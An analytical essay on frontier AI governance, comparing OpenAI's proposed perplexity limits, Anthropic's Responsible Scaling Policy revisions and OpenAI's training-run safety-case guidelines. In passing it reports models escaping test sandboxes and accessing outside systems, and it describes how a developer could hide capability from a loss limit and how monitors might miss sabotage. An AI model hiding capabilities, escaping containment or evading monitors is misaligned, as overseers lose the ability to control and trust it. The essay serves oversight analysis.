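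OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed dataset from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

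The proposal is incomplete as an acceptance criterion, but it has more of the necessary parts than most sentences in safety plans. It specifies a quantity and a consequence. It suggests a range for the first limit but no exact value, and it leaves developers to agree on the shared method and the milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it also doesn't specify who would judge whether a developer has met the criterion. One advantage of the measure over behavioral tests is that there is no staged scenario for the model to recognize, because the developer scores the probabilities that the model gives to existing text.

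Companies are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. A limit of 0.8 would stop only one of them. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for testing every company's models.

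A more serious problem is that perplexity does not reflect the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied to OpenAI on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to his figures for OpenAI's models, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3's loss was roughly the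 same as GPT-4o's.

OpenAI's models show the same pattern over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, they could have stayed within it and still made nearly all the progress of those three years.

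Kaplan also warns that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, without making the model any weaker. A company that wanted to keep training would aim for a worse score than its model deserved, whereas gaming a test usually means seeking a better one. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing one. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, the model's perplexity would be infinite and would never fall to any limit.

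An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a milder version might look like an accident. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a rare symbol, and the company trains the model to give it such a low probability that each one adds 50 to the total loss. The average loss per token rises by 0.05. That would hide about four months of progress at the 2026 pace, or more than two years at the earlier pace. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little more to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. They admit that some cases would be unclear. A company might have good reasons to change how its model divides up text, or to train it to predict several tokens at once, even though these changes raise its perplexity.

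Even companies that comply with the limit would adapt to it. Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also keep finding better training methods during the cap, then use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a limit that also covers this research.

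Kaplan responds by proposing to track, alongside loss, a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they bring back the difficulties of measuring behavior, including models that recognize tests. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity as one part of a larger agreement. They think it is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it at least involves a definite measurement, and they expect developers to amend it as people find loopholes.

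No one can yet derive such a limit from a risk tolerance. The bypass rate in the worked example is one input to an estimate of the probability of mass death, however shaky the other inputs are, but perplexity has no place in any such estimate. A developer can measure a difference of 0.01 in log-perplexity, but no published model estimates how much that difference adds to the chance of a catastrophe. Until one does, the choice to stop at 0.70 rather than 0.68 will be a matter of negotiation.

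## Writing and judging a promise to follow a process

A company that cannot yet quantify its risk can still promise to take certain steps before deciding whether to go ahead. Such a promise is useful only if the steps can change the decision. Anthropic has a detailed procedure of this kind in effect, and OpenAI has published guidelines for one it is still building.

### How Anthropic produces a Risk Report

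Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models it has released and some that only its staff use. Anthropic must describe the threats it considers, the evidence about what its models can do, its safeguards and the risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The procedure has five steps:

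1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks its staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It will "usually" ask trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.
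4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.
5. Anthropic publishes the report and discloses where it has removed something.

Much of this is easy to check. Anyone can count the months between reports, and employees would know whether at least 200 of them had received the unredacted version, as the policy requires. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and if the allegation concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it.

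Anthropic promises less about how it will use the feedback. It says it "may" use the comments to improve the report, so the authors could receive many serious objections and change nothing. The objections would still go to the chief executive and then the board, which makes them hard to hide inside the company. But Anthropic doesn't promise to publish them.

The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. Their approval is needed only when an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

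Anthropic can also release a new model without waiting for a Risk Report. If the model is significantly more capable than those already analyzed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of it. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, but the five steps above apply only to Risk Reports.

Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and is redacted so heavily that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not need outside review if the model fell short of the research threshold. The trust can ask for a review of any report, which partly closes this gap. A table elsewhere in the policy seems to require outside review for every model past the research threshold, but according to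 a footnote, the table only summarizes commitments made in other sections.

Reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead and have reasons to be candid, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers see almost everything and may publish their criticisms, as long as they leave out confidential details.

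The promise is weaker on timing. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore come 37 days after the board receives the report, and the executives will usually have decided before then. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier, but it doesn't promise to reconsider a decision if the reviewers disagree with it.

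About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. Anthropic says the check will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, a Risk Report could put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 50, and the two executives could decide to keep the model in use over the objections of every internal reviewer. If they informed the board the next morning, the third party would find full compliance. It would find a breach if they approved a harmless model but forgot to tell the board for two months. The check is useful for catching skipped steps, but Anthropic does not promise to publish the result.

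### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines followed problems with its own models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, gives two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

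OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

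The guidelines apply to training, whereas many plans concentrate on release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives a good reason for the earlier check, warning that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage them.

According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the documentation should cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, confines it to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and monitors it. The training team should, for instance, find and repair exercises that a model can win by cheating, and keep logs that nobody can alter.

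A colleague then writes a "dissent report" to look for flaws in the safety case and independently assess the risk. The training team has to respond. The head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to verify the argument. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

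The dissent report improves on Anthropic's request for feedback because it gives one person the job of disagreeing and requires the team to reply. A busy employee who receives a long draft and a general invitation to comment may well send nothing.

But OpenAI calls these "initial guidelines", expects them to change and is still writing the framework that will codify them. If the company skipped a dissent report now, it would be going against its own guidance but not breaking a promise. The difference between "should" and "will" may matter a good deal where the law requires companies to follow their published plans.

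### Which steps can stop a run

One way to judge a procedure is to cross out every step that leaves the company free to continue whatever it finds. In Anthropic's case, this removes the drafting, feedback, notice to the board, publication and outside review. The approvals remain because the executives could refuse to approve a report, though no particular finding obliges them to refuse.

An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains two firmer commitments about models past the research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safety.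 Both commitments depend on what other companies do because Anthropic did not want to stop alone while less careful developers continued. In other circumstances, it commits only to "strongly consider" a pause.

Three parts of OpenAI's guidelines also pass this test. Any of the three senior reviewers can veto a run. The company should have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

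The automatic pause is the closest thing in either procedure to an acceptance criterion, because a computer can measure how long an alert has gone unanswered and the pause requires no human judgment. 卜 gives no figure for the time limit, however. The pause limits how slowly staff can respond, not how the model behaves, so an engineer could keep the run going by acknowledging each alert within a minute and doing nothing more. A stronger rule would keep the run paused until someone outside the training team had recorded a reason for dismissing the alert.

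### Why a company might prefer a process

Anthropic once relied more on fixed rules, several of which became unsuitable over time. According to its policy's changelog, an early version used a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. By October 2024, the company had concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not require them. In the same revision, it stopped specifying its tests in advance because predefined tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

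Anthropic also found that requiring a full assessment every three months pushed its teams to run evaluations often when they could have been improving them. It had to revise its current threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and it admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI seems to have had similar trouble. In August, eWeek reported that the company was rewriting safety rules it admitted were out of date.

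Fixed tests also cover only the dangers their authors thought of. A company that had promised only to keep jailbreaks below 1 percent would have kept its promise even while a model broke out of its sandbox. A company required to look for threats and record what it finds has at least some chance of catching one it didn't expect.

A written argument is also valuable because it shows critics which assumptions the conclusion rests on, whereas a test score gives them only one number to dispute. Buhl and colleagues start from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Suppose a safety case argues that sabotage is unlikely because monitors can read the model's reasoning. A researcher who has noticed that newer models reveal less of their reasoning can challenge that assumption before the run begins. Anthropic must also acknowledge in its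 reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are no better, which a pass mark wouldn't show.

These are good reasons, and they apply to AI more than to most technologies, but acting on them also has a drawback. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the rewritten policy, and Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

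Companies also tend to use this defence for more than it covers. Immature science is a reason to leave open which tests a company will run and which safeguards it will need, but not who may reject the safety case or what happens when they do. OpenAI, for example, needed no advance in the science of evaluations to give its chief scientist a veto.

### When the decision comes first

A written argument shows the company's reasoning only if its authors reasoned their way to the conclusion. Authors who know from the start what the conclusion has to be will look for evidence that supports it, and their argument can be wrong even if it is long and well organized.

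The best-documented example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230. It caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died (summarized in Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. According to his report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence technology firm QinetiQ as independent adviser.

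The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, quoted by the London Review of Books in *normalisation of deviance*, found that it was full of errors and "missed the key dangers". The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they already held. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption fatally undermined the whole process.

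On paper, the arrangement had much of what a careful reader would want, including an outside adviser. But BAE Systems rushed the work and cut corners, according to the press report archived in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. In 2004 the company also gave officials and QinetiQ a "misleading impression" of how it had assessed the aircraft's hot air pipes. An adviser who relies on the author's account of the evidence can't easily correct it, so auditors need access to the underlying records as well as the finished argument.

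One crash can't show how often safety cases go wrong in this way. Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence as well as a foregone conclusion, and later described a fundamental failure of "Leadership, Culture and Priorities" in a speech to an oil and gas conference, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *“PIPER 25” OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE*. A competent check of the procedure might have caught the rushed work, though probably not the shared assumption behind it. AI companies are building up a similar record, and each release without a catastrophe makes it easier to assume that the next will be safe too.

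Haddon-Cave wanted to improve safety cases rather than abolish them. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his suggestions for better ones, which he wanted to call "Risk Cases", including that they be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". A short case is easier to challenge because weak assumptions are harder to hide in it. It also matters that work on the case starts early. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin this work at the start of development and continue until the system goes out of use. Work on the Nimrod's safety case began decades after the aircraft entered service, when rejecting the case would have meant grounding a working fleet.

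AI companies also face strong pressure to release models on schedule. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped a test environment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A team writing a safety case under that deadline would have had little doubt that executives wanted it to support release.

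In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) is skeptical of even a stronger arrangement, in which outside auditors could halt a company's development until it satisfied them. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Westover argues that auditors would therefore have to fall back on unprincipled judgments and, under heavy pressure to let development continue, would end up rubber-stamping dangerous projects. Westover would prefer rules that don't require these judgments, such as a ban on using any AI model for AI research in the first six months after its creation.

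This objection is convincing when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be, but less so when a safety case fails for a plain reason. If the case depends on a sandbox and a tester gets out of it, the auditors don't need a mature science of risk to see that the argument has failed, but they do need someone to have written down beforehand that an escape would count as a failure.

### Four questions for a process promise

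A promise to follow a process becomes checkable when it answers four questions:

1. What would defeat the case?
2. Who can reject it?
3. What happens if they do?
4. What will the company publish, including dissent?

Here is an invented promise that answers them all:

> Before each frontier training run, the training team will write a safety case and publish a list of findings that would defeat it. A colleague from another team will spend two weeks trying to produce one of those findings and report the result. The head of safety, the chief scientist and an outside auditor must each accept the case in writing. If any listed finding occurs, or any reviewer refuses or fails to answer, the run will not start until all three accept a revised case. Within 30 days of each decision, we will publish the case, the colleague's report and every refusal. The auditor will check anything we remove from the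 published documents.

**The defeating findings** should follow from the safety case's assumptions. If the case assumes that a monitor catches sabotage, the list might include "the monitor misses more than 10 of 200 planted attempts". If it assumes that the sandbox holds, one escape is enough to defeat it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call safety cases "defensible", which is hard to judge until someone has tried to defeat the argument. The company can replace outdated tests if it does so before seeing the results and keeps the old list public. Reviewers should also be free to reject a case for a reason that isn't on the list. Otherwise, the company could treat every unlisted problem as harmless.

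**The power to reject** a run depends on the voting rule as well as on who the reviewers are. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a serious flaw. If any one of them can block the run, they stop it 87.5 percent of the time. If a majority must object, they stop it 50 percent of the time, and if all three must object, 12.5 percent. Three executives who share a launch date are not independent, so giving each of them a veto may achieve little more than giving one of them a veto. This is the main reason to include an outsider.

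A rejection should stop the run until the people who made it accept a new version. Otherwise the rejection can turn into a discussion while the run continues.

Publication lets outsiders see whether the process ever changes anything. If a company published 30 safety cases and no refusals, readers could ask whether all 30 happened to merit approval or the reviewers were reluctant to refuse. Any dissent should appear in the dissenter's own words, because a summary by the training team will tend to make the objection sound resolved.

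Dissent also requires people who feel safe expressing it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, one of whom had co-led its safety cases program. That October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups. The letter gives only their side. They dispute accusations about outside contacts and confidential information, and don't claim that OpenAI punished anyone for criticizing a safety case. But a colleague who has to write the next dissent report may fear punishment anyway. Anthropic's policy promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy, and a similar promise should cover anyone a company asks to attack a safety case.

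### Applying the questions to both companies

| Question | Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| What would defeat the case? | No list of findings in advance | A new problem that could invalidate it, such as a security flaw |
| Who can reject it? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major part | Any one of three senior leaders |
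| What happens then? | No general rule; delays in two scenarios that depend on competitors | A veto stops the run |
| What does the company publish? | The report, with redactions disclosed; reviewers' comments if there is an outside review | Findings from investigations of serious incidents |

OpenAI's version would be stronger on rejection if the company adopted it as a commitment, because one unconvinced person could stop a run. Anthropic does not specify what happens if its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. Anthropic is stronger on publication because it has promised regular public reports on its models. OpenAI's version mentions a duty to publish the results of investigations but none to publish a safety case or a dissent report, so outsiders might learn why a run went wrong without seeing the argument that had allowed it to start.

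Both companies could fill most of these gaps without better science. Anthropic could publish the strongest internal objections to each Risk Report, list in advance the findings that would make it withdraw a model, and finish any outside review before its executives decide. OpenAI could replace "should" with "will", publish the time limit for safety alerts, and add a reviewer from outside the company with the same veto as the chief scientist.

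## Reading Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and listed the changes in a changelog. Over those three years its limits on models became vaguer, while several of its procedures became more specific:

| Version | Date | Main change | Effect on testing the policy from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
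| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets a test interval, a safety buffer and lists of safeguards | Easy wherever there is a number |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces set tests with an argument, and lists of safeguards with standards | Harder |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Harder for future models |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the attackers that security must stop | Little change, but the standard is easier to meet |
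| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates company plans from recommendations to the industry; adds Risk Reports | Harder for limits, easier for procedures |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Rewrites the research threshold | More precise, but harder to measure |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Easier |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Easier |
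| 3.4 | July 2026 | Makes the research threshold harder to reach | Partly easier to measure |

Version 3.4 was apparently still current in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quoted its wording on 12 November and found no entry on the policy's web page later than the August Risk Report.

### What the first version's numbers exposed

Version 1 allowed Anthropic three months between rounds of testing. It also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that the tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power.

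In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest tests three days late.
- In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step.

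The first two cases were easy to identify because the policy contained numbers. If Anthropic had promised to test "regularly", nobody could have called a three-day delay a breach. The third is debatable because the text was unclear, and only someone who knew how the company had run its tests could have found the fourth. Outsiders learned of all four from Anthropic itself, so they still relied on honest reporting, but the numbers made it harder for the company to review its own conduct and find nothing wrong.

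Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better compliance tracking. It extended the interval to six months. It dropped the fixed buffer because its methods couldn't confidently predict how a model's abilities would grow with scale.

The late tests revealed little, and Anthropic says the extra days improved them. The missing buffer mattered more because Anthropic had promised a measurement it did not know how to make. Dropping the number was honest, but the new policy called only for informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results, while allowing twice as long between tests.

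### From set tests to an argument

Version 2 took effect the day Anthropic reported those shortfalls. It was still strict about consequences, allowing Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was "sufficiently far" from the capability thresholds or the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) were in place. But Anthropic no longer specified the tests in advance. Its staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds, and the policy did not define how far that was.

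Anthropic changed its rules for safeguards in a similar way, replacing a list of specific controls with a standard the safeguards had to meet. This made compliance harder to inspect but tied the rules more closely to whether the safeguards work. Anthropic did require models on general release to pass intensive red-teaming, but it set no numerical pass mark.

A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected that the decision now rested with a chief executive who had a huge incentive to deploy. Another participant replied that version 1 of the policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive's role was to approve or reject a report on the model's abilities. The reply is a useful correction, because version 1 was firmer about when to test than about what to test. But the conflict of interest remains, and it has more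 influence over the result when the standard is vague.

Version 1 had also left the higher safety levels undefined. Anthropic compared this to "building the airplane while flying it" and committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped this commitment in version 2.1, in March 2025, explaining that thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Under the old commitment, the tests for ASL-4 would have been due two months later, when Anthropic first activated ASL-3.

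Version 2.2, published in the same month as that activation, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. It reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. This may well be right, but narrowing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion, and an outside reviewer could have judged the change more easily if it had come a year earlier.

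### A threshold that was hard to rule out

Version 2.1 set two research thresholds. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic then had to write an affirmative case that identified the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold, using assessments it called "more subjective than we would like". A junior researcher is easy to picture, but a model may be far better than one at some tasks and worse at others, and the policy did not specify how many failures would show that the model couldn't do the job.

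Two weeks later, version 3 removed the lower threshold and kept only the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that Anthropic also stopped committing to the affirmative case. It now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" at the higher threshold. Anthropic therefore never had to settle whether its next model could replace a junior researcher, although it published some of the evidence in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

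### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Anthropic's main reason for version 3 is a collective action problem, in which one party's restraint achieves little unless others join in. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. It says that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

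Suppose three developers add yearly risks of 1, 3 and 3 in 10,000, for a total of 7. If the most careful one pauses and each rival gains enough customers and staff to add another 1 in 10,000, the total rises to 8. But if one rival responds to the pause by adopting safeguards that cut its risk from 3 to 1, and the other stays at 3, the total falls to 4. The argument depends on how competitors would react, which nobody can know in advance. Anthropic says only that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe, and that the situation has not yet arisen.

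Another reason Anthropic gives is that it was hard to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped that such a finding would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly, and attention had shifted to competitiveness and growth.

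The last reason is that Anthropic could afford to meet ASL-3, but meeting the next levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites RAND, which considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible" and thinks developers would probably need help from the national security community to meet it. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

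Version 3 therefore has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic plans to maintain protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. The industry column calls for strong arguments. At the research threshold, a developer should show that its models would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if used by a malicious employee with full access or someone backed by a leading state. Anthropic applies the employee condition to everyone up to the chief executive. A reviewer could reject an argument that ignored insiders, but would have no figure for how large an increase in likelihood counts as significant.

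### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3 introduced the two commitments to delay that depend on competitors, along with a weaker one about matching their safeguards. Together they leave a large gap:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
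| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safety is at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close and careless, or Anthropic can't tell | Strongly consider a pause |

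The last situation is probably the most common. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a race this close, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else will catch up soon. The second commitment lapses if even one competitor with such a model is careless. When Anthropic introduced these clauses, it acknowledged that it would often lack the information to know whether they applied.

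Outsiders would find these commitments even harder to test. To show that Anthropic had broken the first one, a critic would need to prove that the company had clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models. Anthropic could make the clause easier to check by defining "soon" as, say, six months and asking an outside body to judge who is in the lead.

### The dispute over version 3

Much of the argument is about how firm the old promise was. Many readers took it to mean that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't keep risk acceptable, but Williams and Freund point to escape clauses in both earlier versions. Version 1 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 broadened this to cover any developer that had passed one of the thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent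 safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to put significant effort into urging the American government to regulate.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a long blog post. Williams and Freund report that he conceded the biggest change was the move away from "implied" promises to pause. He stressed how much work ASL-3 took and how unlikely sufficient regulation looked. Another justification for the new version is that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would force it to pause or pay for expensive safeguards.

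Critics complain that Anthropic let people believe its promise was binding. Some now have less confidence in its new commitments, and some argue that the old promise was stronger than its defenders suggest. The escape clauses support the defenders' claim that the promise was conditional. But version 2 required Anthropic to start from strong safeguards and justify lowering them. Under version 3, it starts from weaker safeguards and adds more if it has a clear lead or its competitors do the same. A company might therefore comply with version 3 by doing nothing, which would have violated version 2.

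Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would attract scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but in their view, a report that admits to high risk and justifies going ahead would not provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their plans without adding anything in return.

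They later became more positive about the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard, and its Risk Reports cover some models that only its staff use. They see three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because invoking the escape clause would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding.

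Their list omits keeping a stated limit and publicly admitting each time the company exceeds it. The Risk Reports come close, since Anthropic must acknowledge significant absolute risk, but without a numerical limit Anthropic can set a different standard for "significant" in each report. Williams and Freund do suggest other commitments that Anthropic could have made without a competitor's cooperation or better science, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability.

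They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic says, the company should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since outlined legislation that would include outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development, which partly answers this criticism.

### Rewording the research threshold

The research threshold matters more in version 3 than before because the commitments to delay depend on it. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic says readers asked whether this meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. It meant doubling the progress of capabilities, which is a different threshold because twice as much research effort may produce much less than twice as much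 progress.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy gave two ways to reach the threshold. The first was for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was for the company to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, provided it was plausible that automation accounted for much of the difference and that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

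Doubling here means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 each year, with computing power and better algorithms each contributing a factor of 3. Doubled progress would therefore multiply effective compute by 81 in a year, not 18.

The comparison in version 3.1 could be met even if the field was moving no faster than before, which Anthropic didn't want. Suppose a shortage of chips would have slowed progress from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, but AI tools bring it back to 9. Progress is then double what it would have been without AI, because a factor of 9 is two years of progress at a factor of 3. Version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest progress Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions. If that was also a factor of 9 a year, progress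 would now have to reach a factor of 81. The company must also consider it likely, not just possible, that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

The new comparison is easier to check because it uses something that happened, whereas nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. It also makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI makes AI research faster and faster, and a steady pace wouldn't qualify. But in the chip shortage example, people might still want stronger controls over AI if it were already doing much of the work.

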